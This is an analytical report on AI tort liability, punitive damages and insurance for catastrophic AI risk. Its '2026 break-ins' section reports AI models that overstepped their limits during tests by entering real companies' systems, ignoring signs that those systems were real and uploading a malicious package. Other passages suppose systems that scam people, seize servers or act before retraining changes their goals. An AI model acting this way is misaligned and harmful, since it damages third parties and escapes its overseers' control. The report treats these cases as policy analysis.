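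Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about the law. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case, Lord Reid said that if a ground is too dangerous for cricket, people shouldn't play there at all. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer would invite punitive damages by telling a jury it had released a dangerous model with no way to reduce the risk. He found no AI case in which a developer had tried this defence. When OpenAI faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, it said it had tested its model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps.

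These precedents suggest that a court could hold a developer liable for a plainly reckless release, but they give less support for liability when the decision is close. In the quarry example, blasting saved $70,000 a year but cost $80,000 in mats and expected damage. A jury is unlikely to find the quarry negligent, but strict liability would stop the blasting. A general-purpose model with many good uses is also very different from a drug that nobody should take, so Weil's worry still applies to systems whose risks only somewhat outweigh their benefits.

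One compromise would apply strict liability only to the most dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that legislators could draw the line clearly. A model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself would presumably count, but the answer is less clear for a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or one that finds them only in simple code. He thinks the sensible way to decide is to weigh each capability's risk against the reasons for releasing it, as negligence courts already do. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would choose among negligence, product liability, strict liability and new legislation depending on how the AI is used or the type of harm.

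Ramakrishnan would also change negligence law to help victims. When a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, he would let the jury infer, without further proof, that the developer was careless. The patient whose appointment an AI agent cancelled could then get her case to a jury, though the developer could still win by persuading it that it had taken reasonable care. In similar cases he would let victims recover purely financial losses, which negligence law usually excludes. He acknowledges that relaxing the burden of proof brings negligence somewhat closer to strict liability. He would keep the defence of reasonable care, partly because it gives a company that could never pay for a disaster some reason to be careful.

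### What developers may prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan does not think any liability rule is enough by itself. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead, but by 2026 he thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that regulation was urgent. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose their safety protocols, but he still calls the existing rules "anemic".

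One of his main reasons is that liability can discourage a company from studying its own products. A test that reveals a danger may later help a plaintiff prove what caused an injury. It may also show that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages.

Because victims must prove causation, tort law can even encourage developers to release models in a riskier way. If a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can keep logs that connect the model to a cyberattack. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims may never be able to show which model the attackers used. Publishing the model increases the risk of misuse but may reduce the damages the developer expects to pay. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability makes this worse, because under negligence the developer at least has to worry that a jury will find that publishing the model was careless.

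This weakens the case for courts under Shavell's knowledge test, which compares what companies and officials know but leaves out what liability leads companies to find out. A company that expects to pay for harm gains from discovering dangers it can fix cheaply. It has less reason to look for dangers it could remove only by giving up a profitable product, and those may be the ones the public most needs to know about.

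Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could increase damages when a company failed to investigate or disclose a harm. They could also make a company's directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent evaluators. He doubts that these measures would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.

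### The gaps Weil leaves to regulation

Weil would also leave some matters to regulators, and he would consider rules for openly published models. He thinks tort law can still apply to publication in some cases. For example, he thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of a model it had published to build a biological weapon. His concern is the less direct harm that follows when a published model helps competitors catch up.

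Theft is another gap in tort liability. A developer might be liable for harm caused after hackers steal its model, but greater liability does little good if it cannot keep out hackers who work for a foreign government. Weil suggests that frontier developers may need some security rules, along with direct government help with cybersecurity.

Liability in one country may also push AI development into another. A treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, enforced each other's tort judgments would do much to solve this, but Weil accepts that it may not be feasible. He also mentions international agreements and antitrust exemptions as ways to slow a race between developers. Sacks later told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for such an exemption, so the antitrust proposal is likely to meet resistance from some of the people who most prefer liability to regulation.

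Weil also expects private lawsuits to work badly if governments nationalise AI as it becomes more powerful. He points out that most forms of administrative regulation would have the same problem.

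## Can liability deter a disaster no company could pay for?

A lawsuit can't take more from a company than it has. Suppose a developer that could pay $100 billion, including its insurance, releases a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm to others is $10 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million, because it would go bankrupt after the first $100 billion. Liability therefore makes it account for only 1% of the harm it risks.

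### The judgment-proof model

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how an injurer in this position behaves. Let x be what the company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident once it has spent that much, L the loss and y the most the company can pay. The best amount of care for society as a whole minimises

x + p(x) × L

but a company under strict liability that looks only at its expected costs minimises

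x + p(x) × y

When y is smaller than L, the company spends too little on care, and when y is very small it spends nothing.

A safeguard that halved the developer's risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so it would be worth up to that much to society. But it would reduce the developer's expected payment by only $50 million, so the developer would spend no more than that on it.

Shavell found that negligence does somewhat better than strict liability here. If a court would find the developer careless for leaving out the safeguard, buying it removes the whole $100 million of expected liability instead of half, so the developer would spend up to $100 million on it. That supports keeping the defence of reasonable care, as Ramakrishnan wants, though $100 million is still a small fraction of $5 billion.

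The same problem affects whether a company takes on a risky project at all. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because the utility can't lose more than $100 million.

Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, any further harm doesn't increase what the company pays. In Noema, Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. The developer would save no money by taking a precaution that cut the toll from two million to one million. After human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit, so the developer would pay nothing.

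How many AI companies would be unable to pay depends on the size of the disaster. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, considered a $20 billion judgment, about the most he thinks commercial insurers would cover for one company. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, given their finances in mid-2025. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge, because either might have had to raise the money from investors who had just seen it cause a disaster.

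Those finances are now well out of date, but Trout's main conclusion probably still holds. He had expected inability to pay to be the industry's biggest incentive problem, but decided that it wasn't, because $20 billion is not a large sum for most of the leading companies. That is reassuring about a $20 billion accident, but not about a $10 trillion one, which would bankrupt any of them.

The model also leaves out every motive except money. A chief executive presumably does not want to die in a catastrophe, whether or not the company would be liable. On AXRP, Weil agreed that destroying the world would be bad for the company that did it, but pointed out that the company's loss would be many orders of magnitude smaller than everyone else's.

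### How likely a near miss has to be

Weil proposes making companies pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller harms that could have been much worse. This works only if such harms are likely enough, companies expect to pay for them, and the precautions that prevent them also reduce the risk of disaster.

The likelihood matters because, as the drug trial showed, a near miss with a 10% chance calls for an award of $20 billion instead of $2 billion. The formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* already adjusts for this likelihood, provided the court uses expected harm.

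The remaining difficulty is collecting the larger award. Weil told AXRP in 2024 that insurance policies tended to stop at around $10 billion, so a $20 billion award would be twice what a typical large policy could cover. For the developer in the opening example, with $10 billion of expected harm and $100 billion to pay it with, the figures are as follows:

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed for full deterrence | Expected payment with that award | Expected payment if the award stays at $10 billion |
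|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| 5% | $200 billion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $100 million |

The third column falls below $10 billion once the award exceeds what the developer can pay. Full deterrence is possible only if a near miss is at least 10% likely, which is 100 times the chance of the disaster. The ratio is 100 because the disaster would cost 100 times what the developer can pay. The larger the disaster, the more likely a near miss has to be for liability to deter it fully.

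Extinction is a much harder case because, at Filan's figure for the value of a life, it would cost 800,000 times what this developer can pay. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction calls for $80 billion in expected damages, which the developer could pay only if a near miss were at least 80% likely. A one-in-100,000 chance calls for $800 billion, which the developer could not pay even if a near miss were certain. Weil accepts that some risks are so high that the award would be too big to collect.

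An award can still deter without covering the full expected harm. If the developer had an 80% chance of a near miss that would take everything it had, $100 billion, it would expect to lose $80 billion and would not release the system for a smaller profit. Whether the correct award was $100 billion or $1 trillion would make little difference. But if the chance of a near miss were 1%, it would expect to lose only $1 billion and might well release the system.

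### Whether dangerous systems fail in small ways first

Nobody knows how often a dangerous AI system would show signs of danger before doing something catastrophic. Filan suggested to Weil that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with little in between. Weil replied that a system with narrow goals or a short time horizon might not care about getting caught. The one running the drug trial, for example, would have its results by then. He also suggested that a system might act before it was strong enough to succeed, because if it waited, it might be retrained and its goals might change.

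Weil's argument requires a high probability that a given system will have a near miss before it causes a catastrophe, but near misses don't have to be common across the industry. If the law worked perfectly, companies would try so hard to avoid the awards that courts would never have to make one. Filan thought ten cases would still be much better than one, since juries vary and some victims never sue. Weil agreed, though he was uneasy about welcoming injuries to real people.

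He acknowledges that if companies can be confident a certain kind of failure will come without warning, some other policy has to deal with it.

A near miss also has to lead to a payment. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, but only half of the victims would discover the cause, sue and win. The developer then has a 5% chance of paying, so the award has to double again. And if the developer thinks the chance of a near miss is 1% when it is really 10%, it will expect to pay a tenth of what the court intended. Weil's insurance requirement is partly meant to correct such mistakes.

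### Removing the small failures and keeping the large risk

Weil told Filan he worries that companies will "iron out" the cases people can sue over without solving the larger problem. For example, a developer could add a filter that stops its system from committing petty fraud. The filter would catch a system that steals whenever it can, but not one that waits for a chance to steal a great deal. The developer could also keep its riskiest system for its own research, where it would have contact with few outsiders who might later sue.

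Weil's formula discourages this, but only up to a point. In the table, a developer that reduces the chance of a near miss from 50% to 10%, without changing the chance of disaster, saves nothing in punitive damages, because the award rises from $20 billion to $100 billion and the expected payment stays at $10 billion. But the court can't collect more than $100 billion. If the developer reduces the chance of a near miss further, from 10% to 1%, its expected payment falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, even though a catastrophe is just as likely as before.

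If courts used Weil's shortcut and left the award at $10 billion, companies would profit from the start by hiding or preventing small failures. The choice between expected and actual harm therefore determines how well the formula protects against the abuse that worries Weil most.

Weil says he sees no strong reason to think that near misses will be rare, or that the cheapest ways to prevent them will leave the large risk in place, but there is also no strong reason to rule out either possibility. Preventing petty fraud protects people from losing money, but it also removes evidence that would have alerted the developer, its insurer and everyone else to a problem.

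### The 2026 break-ins

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' computer systems during tests. Anthropic described four incidents in a September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal their actions.

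These incidents are weaker examples of near misses than the ones Weil had in mind. He described a system that scams people online to build up resources, perhaps takes over the server it runs on, and hurts some people before anyone can shut it down. The Claude models were doing what their testers had asked, but against the wrong targets. They did not resist their developer or pursue a plan of their own. But continuing an attack despite signs that the victim is real is a fault that could matter much more in a more capable system.

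Weil's formula handles this uncertainty by basing the award on the most cost-effective precaution that would have prevented the injury. Fixing the network settings would have prevented the break-ins but done little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so it would justify only a small award. Training the models to stop when their surroundings look real would have reduced both risks, so it would justify a larger one. The network settings were surely cheaper to fix, which favors the small award.

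The compensable harm was probably modest. The affected companies would have had to investigate the break-ins and check or repair their systems, and negligence law often excludes purely financial losses of this kind. Suppose the cost was $2 million and the law allowed the claim. Punitive damages would be $10 million if a jury found that the conduct had carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, but $1 billion if it put the chance at 1 in 1,000. Experts could easily disagree by that much about a kind of failure nobody had studied.

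The break-ins support the assumption that AI systems will fail in alarming but limited ways before any catastrophe. Anthropic published its findings when it faced no special damages for near misses, but a company that might owe $1 billion in such damages would have reason to disclose less. The company whose systems were broken into might never learn which model was responsible. Legislators could require developers to report such incidents, but that requirement would be a form of regulation.

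### Do managers respond to rare disasters?

Ball doubts that ordinary liability does much to prevent catastrophes and thinks managers tend to disregard extreme risks. Trout reviews a good deal of research that suggests the same. In 1977 the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues published a study of people's preference for insuring against probable small losses over unlikely large ones. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later found that people tend either to ignore very small probabilities or to give them far too much weight.

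Most of this research is about individuals, who don't have a large company's risk officers and lawyers. But *Mastering Catastrophic Risk*, a 2018 book by Howard Kunreuther and Michael Useem, reports similar biases inside firms. Older firms did better, especially in industries that had already been through a catastrophe. That is not encouraging for AI, because most of the leading developers are young companies and the industry has not had such a catastrophe.

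Managers may also ignore a rare disaster because doing so is rational for them. John Downer observes in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that they hold a post for a few years and answer to investors who watch quarterly earnings. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a manager who stays for five years has about a 99.5% chance of leaving before it happens. Spending to prevent it will reduce profits in each of those years.

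Ball's claim therefore has reasonable support, though Trout notes that researchers have studied firms much less than consumers. The claim is a stronger objection to ordinary liability than to Weil's proposal, under which companies would pay for the risk of a remote catastrophe when they cause a smaller, more likely accident. An insurance premium would turn that risk into a cost in this year's accounts, which a manager would find harder to ignore than a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster.

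A company that pays nothing for a near miss may not change much. One study Trout cites, by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, concerns the close calls that BP ignored at its Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005.

Trout also asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident. He doubts that Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman would act very differently. Both men have described advanced AI as something that could decide humanity's future, and a company racing to build it may accept a large financial risk to avoid coming second. This is only Trout's intuition, but it counts against any remedy that works solely through money, including insurance.

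### What compulsory insurance can add

A company that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets might cause $100,000 of harm. If he buys full coverage, 70% of the premium pays for losses the victim would otherwise bear. For the AI developer, the share is 99%, because a fair premium would be $10 billion and the developer's expected payment without insurance is $100 million. No company would buy that policy voluntarily, which is the basic case for requiring one.

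*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that requiring companies to hold minimum assets or liability insurance can improve their decisions about whether to take part in a dangerous activity and how careful to be. An insurer that can observe companies' precautions can charge careless ones more, but otherwise insurance makes companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. The requirement may also shut out companies with few assets even when their work would be worth the risk.

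Insurers of AI developers could easily observe some precautions, such as whether an outside team tested a model before release, but would find it harder to tell whether the developer took the results seriously. Trout lists the tools they might use, including audits, conditions on cover, and refusing to insure a company. He also reports sceptics' evidence that insurers sometimes underprice risks to win customers, or encourage customers to hide information and comply only superficially.

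Even a perfect insurer, like the company itself, could pay only so much. The largest single policies for businesses such as airlines and nuclear plants are in the low billions, according to Trout, and no company's policies add up to more than about $20 billion. If the developer bought another $20 billion of cover, it could pay $120 billion in total. For a $10 trillion disaster, the expected payment would rise from $100 million to $120 million, compared with $10 billion of expected harm. Spreading the loss across more insurers would not cover it either, because American property and casualty insurers together had only about $1.1 trillion in surplus.

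An insurer that has promised to pay up to $20 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $20 billion or $10 trillion, so it has a reason to make a disaster less likely but no reason to limit the damage beyond $20 billion.

Weil combines insurance with punitive damages, so the premium would also reflect what the developer might owe after a near miss. That gives the insurer a reason to care about the larger risk. The plan would require changing the law in some states, including California and New York, which do not let companies insure against punitive damages. Weil was still proposing coverage that grows with a system's dangerous capabilities in February 2026, according to a Harvard College talk notice (2026).

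He told Filan that the law should at first set a low limit on what counts as insurable, perhaps $10 billion. A developer that managed to buy a $100 billion policy could then have the limit raised. Victims would collect ordinary damages for harm below the limit, and the jury would count only disasters above it when calculating punitive damages, so the developer would have a reason to find out how much coverage the market could provide.

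### McCluskey's version

Peter McCluskey, a blogger who writes about AI risk, responded to Hanson's plan by suggesting that the world's most ambitious AI developers should carry between $10 billion and $100 billion of insurance. The lower figure is within what insurers sell to their largest customers, but the upper figure is five times Trout's ceiling.

McCluskey guessed that liability would supply about a tenth of the ideal incentive, and he didn't claim that it would make companies pay for the risk of extinction. He was more worried about an overconfident developer than about one that knew its system might kill everyone. In his example, an insurer thinks a system has a 5% chance of starting a minor war, while McCluskey thinks it has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The developer may dismiss both possibilities, but it would still have to pay the premium. At a 5% chance of a $50 billion claim,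 the expected loss is $2.5 billion. *Efficient liability law with costly insurance* (Franzoni, 2026) puts administrative costs at 30% to 40% of the premium in most insurance markets, which would bring the premium to roughly $3.6 billion to $4.2 billion.

This partly answers the objection that companies have limited means. Medium-sized disasters are partly insurable, and many of the precautions against them probably help with larger ones. Trout makes the same assumption about catastrophes that fall short of extinction. But like Weil's argument about near misses, this one works only if medium-sized and larger disasters have common causes.

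McCluskey thought the most likely result of the insurance requirement, at 55%, was a "leaky ban", in which insurance was hard to get but some developers found ways around the requirement. He gave a 20% chance that it would have little effect because companies would pay whatever it cost or insure themselves, and only a 10% chance that it would delay AI by a year or two and lead to much better safety research. He also thought it needed an international agreement, since a country could otherwise let flimsy insurers sell policies that would never pay. He expected the requirement to be slightly harder to carry out than a pause or a ban. He put its chance of producing an important safety benefit at only 5%, but thought that chance worth having because humanity's position looked so precarious.

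### What insurers were selling in 2025 and 2026

A requirement to buy insurance works only if insurers will sell it. According to Trout, very few policies mentioned AI at the end of 2025. Brokers generally expected ordinary business policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot making a false statement. Courts also tend to read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favour. Some large insurers were warning about this "silent AI" exposure, because policies that didn't mention cyberattacks had cost the industry money in the 2010s.

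During 2026 many insurers moved to exclude AI risk from their policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that they appeared to be preparing to do so. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), the exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and property damage, and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found a divided market with no clear standard, in which most insurers still said nothing about AI.

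The wording of the exclusions will probably also cause disputes, as the title of Alan Lyons's insurance magazine article, *Arising Out of AI?* (2026), suggests. If a clerk uses a chatbot to draft an advertisement and then adds a false claim about a competitor, an insurer could argue that the competitor's lawsuit arose out of AI.

Most of these exclusions concern ordinary accidents involving businesses that use AI, rather than catastrophes or the companies that develop AI. But most policies already left out the largest risks. Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that policies also limit the payment for any single claim. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too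 big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. The company's insurance had not fully covered even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

A supporter of free markets could take the insurers' retreat as an expert judgment that this risk is a bad one to insure, or as a sign only that insurers lack data. Insurers charge more for a risk they can't measure, and may refuse to cover it, even if it later turns out to be small. Weil's alternative, raising the capital from investors, would be possible for the richest companies but not for most start-ups.

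*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) takes the second view and proposes four government measures to help a market for AI insurance develop. Allen, who works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants insurance to speed up the use of AI, whereas Weil wants it to slow down a developer whose system is too risky. An accurately priced policy could do both, but a subsidised one would weaken the signal Weil wants developers to receive.

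Insurers' retreat from AI may also affect the law. Abraham and Sharkey, in *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory* (2024), estimate that liability insurance pays 80% to 85% of all tort damages. They found that courts have been more willing to expand liability when defendants could insure against it than when insurance was unavailable or judges weren't sure defendants could get it. If insurers stop covering AI, judges may hesitate to extend strict liability to it, which is another reason Weil's plan probably needs a statute.

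### The nuclear precedent

The United States has already dealt with an industry, nuclear power, whose worst possible accidents were too large to insure. Private companies were reluctant to invest in it in the 1950s, partly because of the possible liability, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the act made reactor operators strictly liable and combined private insurance with a government backstop. Victims claim through the operator even if a supplier was at fault, so they don't have to work out which company caused the accident.

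Since 2024, operators have had to carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that amount, and Congress decides what to do for the victims.

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the act as a possible model for AI. Weil objects that it limits what the industry has to pay and leaves taxpayers or victims to cover the rest. He wants AI developers to bear as much of the extreme risk as possible, because regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe but don't know how to do the same for highly capable AI systems. He thinks the nuclear model makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes.

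A cap would remove more deterrence for a richer company. The developer with $100 billion expects to pay $100 million for its 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. A $20 billion cap would reduce that to $20 million, but both figures are tiny compared with the $10 billion of expected harm. For a company worth $3 trillion, the cap would reduce the expected payment from as much as $3 billion to $20 million. Weil's objection is therefore much stronger for companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft than for a smaller developer, because bankruptcy already caps what the smaller developer would pay.

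Trout takes a more favourable view of the nuclear scheme. In his 2024 paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, he argued that developers alone should bear strict but limited liability for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents. In his later article, he proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against those accidents, ideally through a single mutual insurer they own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, because the developer would still bear the risk.

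A mutual gives each member a reason to watch the others, since all of them pay for one member's accident. The nuclear industry can spread $15 billion over 95 reactors. Five AI developers splitting the same amount would owe $3 billion each, so they would have a strong reason to object if one of them became careless. But they would be close competitors, and might be unwilling to let rivals' inspectors see their unreleased models. A free-market reader might also worry that an insurer owned by the leading companies could keep new ones out of the market by refusing to cover them.

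AI insurance would also be harder to define than nuclear insurance, which covers recognisable accidents at known sites. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover different incidents should require. If criminals use models from three developers to plan an attack on a power grid, it isn't obvious which developer's policy should pay.

For disasters that no insurer could cover, Trout has suggested that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium based on the risk. The developer in the opening example would pay $10 billion before releasing its system, whether or not a near miss ever happened. Trout acknowledges that for extinction this is really a tax, not insurance, and suggests spending the money on safety. The premium would avoid all the difficulties with near misses, but an official would have to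 estimate the risk in advance, a task Weil wants to leave to insurers and juries. The federal government has struggled to price flood insurance, and Trout finds that its terrorism and nuclear schemes did not try to match their charges to the risk.

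## What courts could award under present doctrine

Compulsory insurance and government premiums require legislation. A judge in an injury case can't order either, but can decide whether strict liability applies and whether a large punitive award may stand. Weil's plan depends on both decisions, so the claim that liability is a common-law remedy depends largely on what judges could do under existing law.

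### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

State judges often turn to the American Law Institute's restatements when deciding which activities carry strict liability. The Third Restatement applies it to activities, such as blasting, that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that are not in common usage.

Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School argued in July 2026 that advanced AI is also ultrahazardous. His main example in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* is a test in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. The rest of his argument relies largely on developers' own statements that models are rapidly getting better at hacking and that safeguards remain imperfect. If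 they are right, some risk remains however careful the developer is. Porcaro suggests making the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable. He also likes that jurors would not have to work out from the latest research what reasonable care means.

A developer that tells a jury no amount of care could have prevented a break-in is describing an activity that meets the first requirement for strict liability. Arguing that care would have prevented it gives the developer a better defence against strict liability but helps the plaintiff prove negligence. Judges have often spared defendants this choice by assuming, without much evidence, that ordinary care could control the danger.

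Porcaro concedes that his case "isn't a slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally applied the rule to injuries and property damage, not to stolen data or lost money. The only data known to have been taken from Hugging Face were the answers to a hacking test. He thinks courts might stretch the rule, especially where a computer attack causes physical harm, for example by shutting down a hospital's equipment. Requiring physical harm would not prevent claims over a disaster that kills people, but it could exclude many of the smaller failures that Weil wants to charge for.

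The common-usage requirement may be harder to meet. The Restatement's commentary treats electricity supply as common even where a single company provides it, because the wires reach almost every home. A judge could likewise treat a widely used chatbot as common, even though only a handful of companies train frontier models. Ramakrishnan expects the requirement to become still harder to meet as more developers, including foreign ones, build models with dangerous capabilities. Shavell thinks the requirement is a serious mistake because it exempts every dangerous activity that is common, but trial judges in states that have adopted it must apply it.

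Courts also distinguish between using a dangerous thing and selling it. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's highest court refused to hold a handgun maker strictly liable for a shooting because the danger came from misuse of the gun. On this reasoning, someone who blasts with dynamite is strictly liable, but the company that sold it is not. A developer testing its own agent resembles the blaster, while one that sells a copy of its model to a business is more like the dynamite company. A developer that runs the model on its own computers for a paying customer falls somewhere in between.

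Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Whether usefulness should matter depends on which Restatement of Torts a court follows. The Second Restatement, from 1977, told judges to weigh six factors, including an activity's value to the community. The Third removed that factor, as Simmons (2009) explains, but many state courts still use the older list. Even a judge who follows the newer test may be reluctant to classify a popular product as abnormally dangerous.

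Calo is probably right about most AI products. A plaintiff would have the best chance of winning a strict liability claim if a powerful system physically injured a stranger while its developer was testing it. Porcaro wrote that somebody would eventually try the argument in court.

### The fault that punitive damages require

Strict liability alone would not lead to punitive damages. In most states a plaintiff has to show malice or recklessness, which usually means the defendant intended the harm or knew of a serious risk and ignored it. If engineers warned that a system was deceiving people and managers released it anyway, a jury could find recklessness. If the company tested the system thoroughly and honestly believed it was safe, it would owe nothing beyond compensation. Weil wants punitive damages in both cases because the company imposed the same risk on the public.

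Weil believes state courts could drop the requirement on their own authority, but they can do so only where judges made the rule. In California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, judges can't relax it because the Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Other states cap punitive damages by statute. Florida generally allows no more than three times the compensatory damages or $500,000, whichever is greater. As of Viscusi's *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998), Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington did not permit punitive damages, though New Hampshire had narrow exceptions.

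### The constitutional limit

The Supreme Court has also set constitutional limits on punitive damages that apply in every state. Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, bought a new BMW and later learned that the company had repainted it before the sale. A jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, which Alabama's highest court reduced to $2 million. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that even the reduced award, 500 times the compensation, violated due process. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of the award to the harm, and the civil penalties for similar misconduct.

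*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) made the limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages more definite. Utah's highest court had upheld a jury's award of $145 million in punitive damages to a couple against their insurer, on top of $1 million in compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, saying that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. It added that when compensation is substantial, a ratio of one to one might be the most the Constitution allows.

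In Weil's drug trial example, the punitive award is $2 billion, 200 times the patients' $10 million in compensation. At nine to one, the highest single-digit ratio, the punitive award would be $90 million. That would remove most of the company's incentive to take precautions. With the larger award, it had reason to spend $500 million on a delay that halved the risk of catastrophe, but it would not spend that much to avoid a total bill of $100 million.

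Weil's reasoning suggests that courts should compare the punitive award with the $2 billion of expected harm the company imposed on everyone else, rather than with the patients' injuries. The award equals that expected harm. The Court has left some room for such an argument. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, a ratio of 526 to 1. TXO, an oil and gas company, had made a bogus claim to its victim's drilling rights, and the Court took into account the millions the victim could have lost if the scheme had worked.

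*Gore* also allows higher ratios when especially bad conduct causes only a small financial loss, or when an injury is hard to detect. Lower courts have allowed such ratios. In *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), a motel had knowingly rented out rooms with bedbugs. Two guests each received $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 37 to 1. The appeals court reasoned, much as Polinsky and Shavell had, that awards should be higher when wrongdoers often escape suit.

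*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a case about a smoker's death, poses a difficulty for Weil. The Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. It also said that the potential harm relevant to judging an award is harm the plaintiff might have suffered. In *TXO*, the same company suffered the actual harm and faced the potential harm, but almost all of Weil's $2 billion represents harm to people outside the lawsuit. A drug-trial patient certain to die in the catastrophe would have faced a 1 in 500 chance of losing a life valued at $10 million. The patient would receive $20 million under Weil's formula for an expected loss of $20,000.

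A jury may still treat a risk to many people as evidence that the conduct was especially reprehensible, which could support a larger award. The award in *Williams*, about 97 times the compensation, survived when the case went back to Oregon. But in *State Farm*, Utah's highest court had defended the $145 million award partly on the ground that the insurer would be punished in at most one of every 50,000 cases, and the Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm the couple had suffered. A trial judge today would probably cut Weil's $2 billion award drastically, even if the jury had calculated it correctly.

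### Tracing the harm

Before a court can award damages, the plaintiff has to show who caused the injury. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an openly published model and runs it on a cloud company's computers. If the agent harms another firm, the model's maker, the cloud company, the business and whoever gave the agent its task might each blame the others.

In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), the law professor Anat Lior proposes extending to AI agents the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' torts. The "employer" would be whoever had the most power to monitor and direct the agent. Early in an agent's development that would often be its developer, but as agents become common it would more often be the business operating them. If several companies shared control, the victim could collect the full award from any of them. Lior thinks an AI agent could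 never act outside the scope of its employment, because it exists only to carry out tasks. Her argument would remove one of Solowey's doubts about the employer rule, but few judges have had occasion to consider it.

Lior would use market share liability when nobody can tell whose model caused the harm. California's highest court created this rule in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) for women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that many companies had sold in identical form. Each company paid according to its share of the market. Suppose criminals use an unidentified model to steal $1 million, and three developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. They would owe $500,000, $300,000 and $200,000. Lior thinks AI models are similar enough for the rule to work, but courts have rarely applied it beyond DES. It also fits AI models less well than identical pills, because one developer may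 have trained its model to refuse a criminal's request that another model would carry out, and the careful developer would still pay its share.

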